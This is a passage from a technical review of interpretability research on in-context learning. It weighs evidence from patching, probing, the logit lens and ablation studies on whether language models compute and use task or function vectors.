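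Todd and colleagues tested whether the function vector works because it adds the heads' outputs earlier than they would normally arrive. Instead of adding a single vector, they added each head's average output at that head's own layer. On shuffled prompts, this worked as well as the single vector for all six tasks. On zero-shot prompts, it matched the vector on most tasks but did worse on French and better on the past tense. So inserting the outputs all at once does not explain the function vector's effect, although the test still uses averages and still adds them on top of the heads' own outputs.

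Patching results can depend heavily on whether a vector replaces the state or is added to it. When Todd and colleagues added the averaged full state to GPT-J's zero-shot runs, accuracy on the six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state in the same model and got 72% on one task, country to capital. The comparison is rough because the layers, prompts and data differ. Still, adding a full state leaves the residual stream with two copies of whatever the old and new states share, which doesn't happen in an unpatched run. A low score after addition is therefore weak evidence that a state doesn't encode the task.

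### From working everywhere to being used

Defenders of the mechanism argue that because a vector from one kind of prompt can induce the task in other layouts and in running text, the model must have a standard way of representing the task and acting on that representation. Based on the results in running text, Todd and colleagues suggest that the attention heads carry a representation similar to one the model uses when it predicts ordinary text.

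The sentences don't show this directly. Without the vector, GPT-J produced the antonym in at most 2.7% of cases in the five antonym templates. It usually did something else, such as giving a definition, and adding the vector changed that. A better test would look for the vector in text where GPT-J produces antonyms without help, such as "The opposite of clean is".

The argument from portability is stronger when it considers where the vector came from. Hendel and colleagues copied a state the model had computed, rather than designing a vector to produce antonyms, and they tuned only the layer. An arbitrary list of 4,096 numbers would almost never have this effect, so the copied state must contain information about the task in a form that later layers can use. This is more than a correlation, but it doesn't show what the later layers do when the demonstrations are also available as a source.

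A vector's origin is weaker evidence about ordinary in-context learning the harder the experimenter searched for a vector that works. Todd and colleagues already search to some extent, because they select heads by their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues go furthest. They adjust all of a vector's entries by gradient descent until adding it makes the model answer zero-shot queries correctly, and they take nothing from an ordinary run. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, these learned vectors reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for copied states and 37.3% for function vectors. The learned vectors did slightly better than the model did with eight demonstrations.

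Learned vectors also work where the extracted ones don't. When added to the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, they reached 78.4% accuracy, while both extracted kinds stayed below 3%. They kept much of their effect in late layers too. A model can therefore perform a task in response to a vector it never computed, at a position where its own task vectors have almost no effect. Yang and colleagues see their vectors as a way to study how task vectors act in general, and the two kinds may well share mechanisms. But accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the learned vectors are more natural to the model.

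Later work on transfer between prompts also qualifies the defenders' premise. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran 4,032 transfers between prompt templates, covering 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the average last-position state with demonstrations minus the average without them. A vector that worked in its own template usually worked almost as well in others. In the Gemma 2 models, the plural vector scored at least 99.4% both in its own template and in others.

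However, every template names its task, in phrases such as "antonym(clean) =", so the vector may only need to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. Consistent with this, vectors worked best on the tasks that the models did well without them, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and don't teach new ones. That is compatible with natural use, but portability is easier to achieve when the receiving prompt names the task.

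Transfer looks worse when the formats differ more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built function vectors for seven relations from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt ended with the query "salty". The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket.

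These vectors evidently encode something like "antonym, in this format". Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one format into another, and again found the same function-vector heads. The heads may thus do the same job in every format while producing different vectors. This weakens the idea that each task has one portable vector, but it isn't evidence against models using task vectors naturally. A model could compute a format-specific vector from the demonstrations and use it in the same run, even if that vector failed in a multiple-choice prompt. The learned vectors suggest that a vector can also be portable without being used naturally.

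### Best layers, filtered queries and missing accuracy

Choosing the layer on development data is sound as long as the final test uses other examples, but a high score then shows only that a copied state works at some layer. A claim about mechanism should also explain why it works there and how widely the effect extends. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated both interventions on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks. Task vectors often scored well at the best layer, but their average score across layers was low. The best range of layers also differed widely between models and tasks, whereas the peaks in the original experiments were similar.

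Their summary counts the combinations of model and task in which a vector, at its best layer, reached a given share of the accuracy with five demonstrations:

| Share of five-shot accuracy reached | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

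Da Silva and colleagues tried eight head counts and eight scaling factors at every layer and took the best result on 50 word pairs, so the middle row is a generous estimate. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. A sum over that many heads is very different from the small, specialised set that Todd and colleagues describe.

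Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. Their results show that no single recipe finds a working vector in every model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models use such vectors, because a failed patch may mean only that the researchers inserted the vector at the wrong layer or left out some of the heads when building it. Task vectors also worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters.

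The filtering in the original function-vector experiments is a smaller worry. Todd and colleagues test a vector only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so their accuracies are shares of those queries, not of all queries. Without the filter, they found very similar zero-shot results in GPT-J, with slight drops on a few tasks. The filter also makes the remaining gap easier to interpret, because the score with demonstrations is 100% by construction. At 57.5% in GPT-J, the vector therefore failed on more than two in five queries that the model can answer with demonstrations.

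Such a gap could arise partly because the patched vector, an average over a hundred prompts, only approximates the task vector the model uses, and partly because the model does some of the task by other means. Adding the same function vector to shuffled prompts brings GPT-J to 90.8%, 33 points higher than adding it to a bare query. The difference comes from what the shuffled demonstrations supply beyond the vector. They still show the layout and the kind of word that counts as an answer, and some models can guess a task from its mismatched pairs.

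## Whether the task can be read from unpatched runs

A copied last-position state meets the presence condition almost by definition, since the model computed it in an unpatched run. Showing that such states encode the task is harder. If the last-position states in antonym runs share no feature that distinguishes them from those in synonym runs, later layers cannot get the task from that position. Researchers can look for such a feature without altering the run, by recording the states and trying to identify the task from them.

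### Reading a state without changing it

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on recorded states. In the running example, researchers would record the last-position state on a few hundred antonym and synonym prompts, train the probe to predict the task on some of them, and test it on the rest. If it does well, the states contain information that distinguishes the tasks in a form this kind of classifier can use, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used, h1 always equals the input, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly, yet h1 has no connection to the output.

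A probe may also succeed because it is good at learning, whatever the states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes with craftspeople, whose work depends on more than the materials they are given. They propose a control task, in which the same probe has to learn random labels for the same inputs, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

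A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 40% on random ones has a selectivity of 50 points. If it scored 85% on the random labels, the 90% would mean little. In tests on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

High selectivity is evidence that the states encode the property. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features, according to Barez and colleagues. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example of how misleading a low value can be. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although another comparison had suggested that the probe was highly selective. The control gave each distinct word one fixed random tag, so any state that identifies the word also determines its tag. The control score therefore partly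 reflects the state and not just the probe.

Control labels can also expose superficial cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a chain of thought will recover the answer when patched. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control. A probe for tasks may similarly rely on vocabulary, distinguishing "country to capital" from antonyms only because one set of prompts is full of countries.

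The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state, as if no layers remained, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At layer 20, for example, a high rank for "dirty" means the state already points towards that answer, while a high rank for "opposite" means it points towards a name for the task. Either result shows that part of the state lines up with the output matrix, but the remaining layers may not use that part. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a state can hold information in directions that the output matrix doesn't convert into token scores.

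Representational similarity analysis measures how similar the model's states are for each pair of prompts, then tests whether prompts that share a property, such as the task, have more similar states than prompts that don't. A high score shows that the property organises the states even when the prompts differ in other ways. Like the other methods, this analysis doesn't show whether later computation in the model responds to that structure.

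### Clusters and words in the early evidence

Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 task vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category lay near one another. Vectors for the same task were also closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the vector depends more on the task than on the particular demonstrations and query.

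Most of the tasks, however, differ in vocabulary as well as in rule. A state that encoded only "this prompt is about countries" or "this prompt contains French" would also produce clusters. Even when two tasks share their inputs, their outputs can distinguish them. For example, the past-tense task has outputs like "walked", while the gerund task has outputs like "walking". Separate clusters for returning the first and the last item of a list are harder to explain by vocabulary, because the two tasks have the same kinds of inputs and outputs.

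Hendel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to task vectors from LLaMA 13B. The top ten tokens for translating French to English included "English" and "equivalent", and those for matching countries to their capitals included "capital", "cities" and "administrative". The prompts never contained words that describe the task, so the model must have derived them from the demonstrations.

The lists are noisy, though. "Mason", "Santi" and "utter" also rank among the top ten for translation, and "Conc" appears for both translation and capitals. "English" might also describe the language of the answer rather than the task of translating. Counting how often it appears for antonyms, whose answers are also in English, would help separate these readings. The projections suggest that some ordinary states contain a description of the task, but they can't show that later layers need that description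 to answer.

### When a readable task goes with a correct answer

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduces the vocabulary problem by using tasks with similar inputs. In one family, the model reads a sentence and returns its first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the other, it combines two five-digit binary numbers with one of six logical operators (AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR or XNOR). Each family also has a Null task, in which the answers are random.

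Their measure, task decodability, is the share of prompts whose task is correctly predicted from the model's state just before the answer. They record this state for 100 prompts per task, find the ten states nearest to each one, and predict the most common task among those ten. They use the layer where decodability peaks, which in Llama 3.1 8B is layer 15 of 32 for the sentence tasks and layer 13 for arithmetic. With four demonstrations, decodability averaged 0.68 for the sentence tasks and 0.43 for arithmetic. Guessing would give about 0.15.

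The results behind these averages varied widely by task. States for nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed distinct groups, while those for adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with the Null states. Additional demonstrations made the tasks easier to separate, though how much they helped also varied widely. Ordinary runs therefore contain a state that identifies some tasks among close alternatives, though this method finds little sign of one for other tasks.

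The arithmetic result has another possible explanation. If the input digits are random, AND and NOR produce a 1 in a quarter of positions, OR and NAND in three quarters, and XOR and XNOR in half. The Null answers are random digits, so about half of them are also 1s. A state that recorded only the share of ones in the demonstrated answers would therefore make XOR and XNOR look like Null, as Han and colleagues found. A classifier that could identify only which of these three groups a prompt belonged to would be right in three of seven cases, or 43%, which happens to match the measured average. The states may still contain other information, since AND and OR were much more decodable than other operators, which the share of ones alone would not predict. But matching the inputs does not rule out simple cues in the outputs.

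Decodability also predicts performance. Tasks with more decodable states generally had higher accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, and Han and colleagues found the same trend in Llama 3.1 70B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. Decodability and accuracy also rose together across training checkpoints of OLMo 7B. These results are correlational. A model that has seen many examples of AND during training may both recognise the operator more easily and apply it better, even if the readable part of the state does not affect the answer.

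In the first of three further experiments, all of which intervene on the model, Han and colleagues patched the average state for either the correct task or the Null task into Llama's middle layers. For the most separable tasks, the correct average improved accuracy by up to about 14% and the Null average reduced it by up to about 15%. For the overlapping tasks, the improvement was about 2% and the reduction about 6%. Both patches overwrite any information the state held about the query, so losing that information can't explain why one patch helps and the other harms. The results are therefore causal evidence that the state's content matters, but they don't show that the effect comes from the state's distance from other tasks' states, which is what decodability measures.

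The other two experiments change the model's weights or its prompt:

| Condition in Llama 3.1 8B | Sentence tasks: decodability | Sentence tasks: accuracy | Arithmetic: decodability | Arithmetic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

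Fine-tuning the first ten layers raised both decodability and accuracy, and it raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the last ten did. Han and colleagues take this as support for a causal relation between decodability and accuracy. But they trained the layers to produce correct answers, which could have changed much besides how well the states separate, so the experiment doesn't establish that relation.

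The last two rows show that decodability and accuracy can diverge widely. Fine-tuning the last ten layers can't change states in the middle of the network, so decodability stayed the same, but arithmetic accuracy rose by 40 points because later layers had learned to get better answers from equally separable states. When the prompt stated the task, decodability was nearly perfect for the sentence tasks, but accuracy was only half of what fine-tuning the early layers achieved. Han and colleagues treat the prompting result with caution because the classifier may be detecting the added words. In arithmetic, decodability was already high in the first layers.

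They also studied a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, where they knew exactly what the model had to infer. Each answer was a weighted sum of four of the 16 numbers in the input, and the hidden task was which of four fixed groups the sum used. Partway through training, the layer 5 states for one group had separated from the rest, while the other three still overlapped. Patching in another group's average state raised the error sharply if the two groups had separated, but had little effect among the three that still overlapped. By the end of training, all four had separated, and patching in any other group's average raised the error noticeably.

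This is stronger evidence than the correlation in large models, because the examples stayed in the prompt and the error followed the inserted state. It shows that a transformer can learn to rely on a state that identifies the task, though a language model trained on ordinary text may learn one that identifies it less clearly. Even for small transformers, the paper is unclear about how general the pattern is. In a mixture of different types of regression, the main text reports good performance despite heavily overlapping states, while the appendix describes the same figure as showing clear separation.

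### The same concept in different formats

A state that identifies "antonym" among prompts with one layout may not do so when the layout changes. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so Opiełka and colleagues asked whether other heads encode the concept more consistently. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals.

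Opiełka and colleagues ran 50 prompts for each concept in each format, 1,050 in all, and applied representational similarity analysis to every attention head. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on each pair of prompts. They marked each pair 1 if the two prompts shared a concept and 0 if they didn't, regardless of format, and correlated the similarities with these marks. A head scores well if its output for an English antonym question resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym question more than its output for an English synonym question. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector.

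These heads, which encode a concept most consistently, were largely different from the function-vector heads, whose average outputs best restore the answer. The two top-five lists had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random selections of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten.

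A probe on the concept heads could therefore detect "antonym" in any format and still be misleading about what produces the answer. Adding a concept vector to a zero-shot prompt had almost no effect, but it worked when the prompt already contained the concept alongside a competing one. In prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet" after "salty" by 35 to 54 percentage points. Later layers can evidently respond to this information, but these results don't show that they rely on it in ordinary runs.

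Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, or they may belong to a backup circuit that usually contributes nothing. Their patching doesn't distinguish the two, and doing so would require removing the heads from runs with demonstrations. If the concept heads are only a backup, the task can be read from them even though the model usually doesn't use that information.

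Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of the function-vector heads clustered by concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked among the top ten in all three formats. Their outputs also encoded the concept within each format, but were nearly perpendicular across formats. The concept can therefore be read from these heads' outputs in ordinary runs, though they represent it differently in each format.

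Another way to test whether the same task produces the same state is to compare demonstrations with instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They adapted Todd and colleagues' procedure by averaging attention-head outputs over prompts with successful instructions, then looking for heads that restored the answer when unrelated text replaced the instruction. Adding the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

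The instruction vectors came mostly from other heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads in the larger models would share fewer than one on average. The shared heads' outputs were more alike in later layers, which suggests that the processing of the two kinds of prompt partly converges.

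Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the two vectors carry complementary information, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. When Davidson and colleagues swapped the two sets of heads, function vectors made from the instruction heads' outputs on demonstrations generally lost less accuracy than vectors made from the demonstration heads' outputs on instructions. The instruction heads thus seem to play a minor part when the model works from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

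Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists. They also didn't test copied states, which contain much more than the summed outputs of 20 attention heads. As with formats, the differences are evidence against treating a vector from demonstrations as the model's general concept of a task, but the model may still use that vector when it works from demonstrations.

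### Steering where the lens finds no answer

A model might also use information that researchers can't find. In the same study as the 4,032 transfers between prompt templates, Nadaf compared the logit lens with steering, which adds a vector to change the model's behaviour, on 12 tasks in six models. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf applied the lens at every layer of zero-shot runs and counted how often the first token of the right answer was among the top ten. Nadaf treated either method as successful if it scored above 10%.

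Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and found only three. In the other ten, steering worked and the lens did not. The most striking case was country to capital in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the vector reached 88% on one template while the lens never got above 5.6%.

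The vectors also looked meaningless through the lens. Even those that steered with over 90% accuracy projected to fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than a direction towards the answer. That fits, since one antonym vector has to produce "dirty" for "clean" and "small" for "big".

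The gap between steering and the lens is harder to interpret, partly because the lens was applied to runs without the vector. The base Llama model gives the right capital in only 8% of those runs. At the last layer, the lens is essentially the model's own calculation of its next token, so a low score there confirms that the model wasn't about to give the right capital. When steering then works, it shows that the vector changed the computation, not that an unreadable answer was already there.

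Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, readability on the object-colour task rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals in the base Llama model, it stayed at or below 7.8% in all later layers. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or MLPs without leaving a trace that the lens can read. But if the model is about to produce an answer, the lens must be able to read it at the last layer. A simpler explanation is the difference in scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens checked only for one specific first token. The capital may have come later in the text or started with a different token.

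The same difference affects the first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases. Because a match anywhere in the generated text counts, a model that just repeated "clean" would get credit for "c".

Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. The first, a tuned lens, learns to rescale and shift the entries of each layer's state to resemble the final layer's. It closed only one gap in an analysis that counts 14 instead of ten. The second, a two-layer neural network, was tested on words absent from its training data and paired with a control task. It closed five of the original ten gaps. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, for example, it placed the right first letter among its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens.

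Nadaf describes the remaining five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them involve the object-colour task, where a probe could hardly have passed the test. The task has so few possible answers that a decoder can put nearly all of them in its top ten without any information about the object. The control scored between 88% and 99%, and Nadaf required the probe to beat it by at least five points. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, even a perfect probe would have failed because the control reached 98.5%.

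On other tasks, the network missed information that the states contained. For the past tense in both Mistral models, it scored 0% while the logit lens scored 100%. This is probably because almost every verb has its own past tense, so the right answers for the test words never appeared in the network's training data. Its failure is therefore little evidence about what the states contain.

These experiments don't test whether a task vector is present. They look for the answer, such as "dirty", in runs without demonstrations, but a test of presence would need to decode the task, such as "antonym", from runs with demonstrations, as Han and colleagues do. Nadaf's zero-shot templates also name the task, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

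Even then, a failure to decode would not prove that the task is absent. Suppose that antonym runs produce the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, while synonym runs produce (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both tasks, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero. No linear probe can classify all four states correctly. But a layer with two ReLU units can compute

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

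which is 0 for every antonym state and 1 for every synonym state. A model with such a layer could use the state to choose between the tasks in every ordinary run, while a linear probe failed to read it and an averaged vector lost it altogether.

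## How unpatched runs build the vector, and what happens when its heads are removed

A state can identify the task perfectly and still have no influence on the answer. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on it by disabling the heads that write the function vector while leaving the demonstrations in the prompt. The scores Todd and colleagues used to select those heads don't show how well the model would do without them in an otherwise intact run.

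### Removing the function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt ran this test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 2. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which earlier research had treated as the main source of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Dalloway" and raises its probability as the next word. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. During the repetition, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

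Yin and Steinhardt scored the function-vector heads on 26 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and measured the damage from removing them on 19 others, so that a head would not look important just because it suited the tasks used to find it. Each evaluation task had 100 prompts, with ten demonstrations per prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the task dataset. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this meant removing about 10 to 205.

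Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. The gap between the first two effects shrank as more heads were removed, possibly because the two lists of heads overlapped more as they grew longer. When each list held only the top 2% of heads, seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the rest had an overlap of 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

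Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

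The paper plots these accuracies as curves, on a scale from about 0.2 to 0.5 for Pythia 6.9B, and its text gives no numbers for the drops. It is therefore easier to tell which kind of head matters more than how much of in-context learning depends on either. The rule also separates the two kinds imperfectly, because it protects only the top 2% of induction heads. A function-vector head at the 95th percentile for induction can still be removed, along with some induction behaviour.

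A head's function-vector score did not reliably predict how much a model depends on it. The damage from ablation showed a clear trend with model size, but the scores did not, and they were very low in Llama 2. The mismatch was greatest in Pythia 2.8B. Removing its function-vector heads hurt accuracy, as in the other models, but adding their summed outputs to shuffled-label prompts failed to restore most of it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model's unusually small heads may be the reason.

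In training checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. But few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, so partly trained models seem to learn something from demonstrations by at least one other route before they have strong function-vector heads.

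### What else goes missing with a head

The output of one head in one antonym run can be split into three parts:

a = μ + t + r

Here μ is the head's average over all tasks, t is the difference between its antonym average and μ, and r is whatever is particular to this prompt, such as a trace of "clean". Todd and colleagues' function vector is the sum of μ + t over the selected heads. If mean ablation uses the average over all tasks, it leaves only μ and deletes t + r. The resulting loss of accuracy might come from deleting t, which would support the claim that the model needs its function vector, or from deleting r, which is not part of the function vector.

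The rest of the network may also respond to the missing heads. Suppose the function-vector heads add 3 points to the margin in favour of "dirty", and a backup head adds 2 points only when they are disabled. Ablation then lowers the margin by only 1 point, making the heads look a third as important as they are. Ablation can also make the heads look more important than they are, if the unnatural combination of outputs disrupts later layers' work on things the removed heads had no part in.

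Two of Yin and Steinhardt's results make it unlikely that general disruption explains the whole drop. They found the same pattern when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head, although each replacement distorts the run differently. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this quantity more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of what happened with few-shot accuracy. If removing function-vector heads impaired the model's use of context in general, both measures should have worsened. The contrast weakens in larger models.

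A further check would be to remove the same heads from runs without demonstrations, where they should contribute little. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) did this for induction heads and found practically no effect on two measures of the model's hidden states, which it attributes to the absence of demonstrations to copy from. Running the same check on function-vector heads would show how much of the effect of removing them is specific to in-context learning.

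By contrast, Crosbie and Shutova report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that removing even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32% in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. On language tasks, few-shot performance fell close to the level without demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt respond that some of the removed heads also served as function-vector heads. They may be right, but neither of these models was among the 12 they studied, and abstract patterns may depend more on literal repetition than antonyms do.

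### Taking out less than a head

No published experiment seems to remove only t from runs with demonstrations, leave the heads' other output alone and measure the drop in accuracy. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, but they restored part of a state instead of removing it. They gave Llama 3 8B demonstrations of factual relations, and corrupted versions in which the demonstrations no longer shared a concept. They then copied into the corrupted run only the part of the clean run's residual stream that lay in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside the subspace restored none of it.

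Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from other tasks had little effect, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the result. When the copied part came from a run on another relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation.

Write P for the projection onto the subspace. Copying the complement into the corrupted run produces the state

P·h_corrupted + (1 − P)·h_clean

Starting with the clean run and overwriting only its concept part would produce the same state. At the patched location, then, Tang and colleagues did something very like a removal, and it left the model no better than the corruption did. But the demonstrations in the rest of the prompt were still corrupted. In a true removal test they would be intact, and later heads could attend to them again and perhaps make up for the loss. Tang and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour that patching can recover,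 and say they have not recovered the full circuit.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, remove directions from runs with demonstrations, but many at a time. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Gemma 1 2B into features. To find the features that matter in a task vector, they searched for a small weighted combination of them that still induced the task in zero-shot prompts. This search, which they call task vector cleaning, discarded about 70% of the active features without weakening the vector.

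Some of the remaining features were what they call task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, 89.8% of these features' total activation fell on the arrows. They also activate in ordinary text without any intervention. For example, an antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite word. The same feature is thus active during the task in both ordinary text and lists of demonstrations, which injecting function vectors into sentences could not show.

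Kharlapenko and colleagues then estimated how much each feature affected the model's predictions in few-shot prompts and set the most influential ones to zero. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is performance, M the whole model, C the features left in place, and ∅ the model with all the candidate features removed. A value of 1 means no loss. For each task they removed features until this value fell to 0.3, and then tested the same damaged model on other tasks. The other tasks mostly survived, apart from close relatives such as translation into a different language.

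Damage confined to antonyms is hard to explain as a general breakdown, though it doesn't isolate a single task direction. Removing whole heads cannot give this kind of evidence, because the same heads serve every task. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove several hundred features, across the layers they searched and at several types of token, to severely degrade performance on a task. They often saw several features competing for the same role, which they connect with language models' ability to compensate for damage. Their performance measure covered the later demonstrations in each prompt as well as the final answer.

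The same search found a second group of features, active almost entirely on the demonstrations' outputs, such as "cold" and "small". These task-detection features mark that a task has just been completed. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the strongest detection feature for a task and held all attention weights fixed, the matching execution features at the arrows became less active. The exceptions were matching people to professions and turning verbs into gerunds. For most tasks, then, information about the rule reaches the arrow from the outputs of earlier pairs.

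### From the demonstrations to the last arrow

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced that path one demonstration at a time. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B on five tasks it does well: copying, capitalisation, past tenses, capitals, and matching athletes to sports. Their method cuts connections between positions. For instance, to cut the link from "cold" to the last arrow, they replaced what the arrow receives from that word's position with what it would receive in a prompt of random words, in every layer at once. All other positions still received the original information from "cold".

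The first circuit included only the links that the simplest account requires. Information could pass from each input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the last arrow. This parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. With added links between demonstrations, such as from "cold" to "small", the circuits recovered at least 90% on all five tasks at ten demonstrations. Circuits chosen on the 2-billion-parameter model did equally well in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

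In these experiments, unlike the zero-shot injections, the demonstrations stay in the prompt, no one supplies the task from outside, and the score is the model's own accuracy on the query. Bakalova and colleagues located the function-vector heads for each task and found that most belonged to the circuit, where they mainly carried information from the demonstrations' outputs to the last arrow. In these runs, the heads that Todd and colleagues identified by patching lie on a path the model needs.

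Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information travels along that path. They let the last arrow read the outputs of a different prompt for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model wasn't relying on the particular words. Next they used pairs with the right kinds of words but the wrong relation, such as "France → London". The model failed on four tasks but kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the athletes task, evidently because a list of people and sports is enough to suggest the task.

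They also tested whether the model relies most on the demonstrations closest to the query, as a nearest-neighbour method would. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector, called a key, from each position it can read. If those weights depended on similarity to the query, swapping in vectors computed for another query or for other demonstrations should misdirect the head. The swap had almost no discernible effect on accuracy across all five tasks. This rules out one of the main alternatives to a task summary, at least for these tasks in this model. Other researchers have described similarity-based retrieval in text classification, and Bakalova and colleagues think models may well use a different circuit there.

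Links between demonstrations become more important when some pairs are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so that pair fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of the ten pairs had this problem:

| Connections left in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Parallel circuit only | 56% |
| Parallel circuit and links between neighbouring pairs | 68% |
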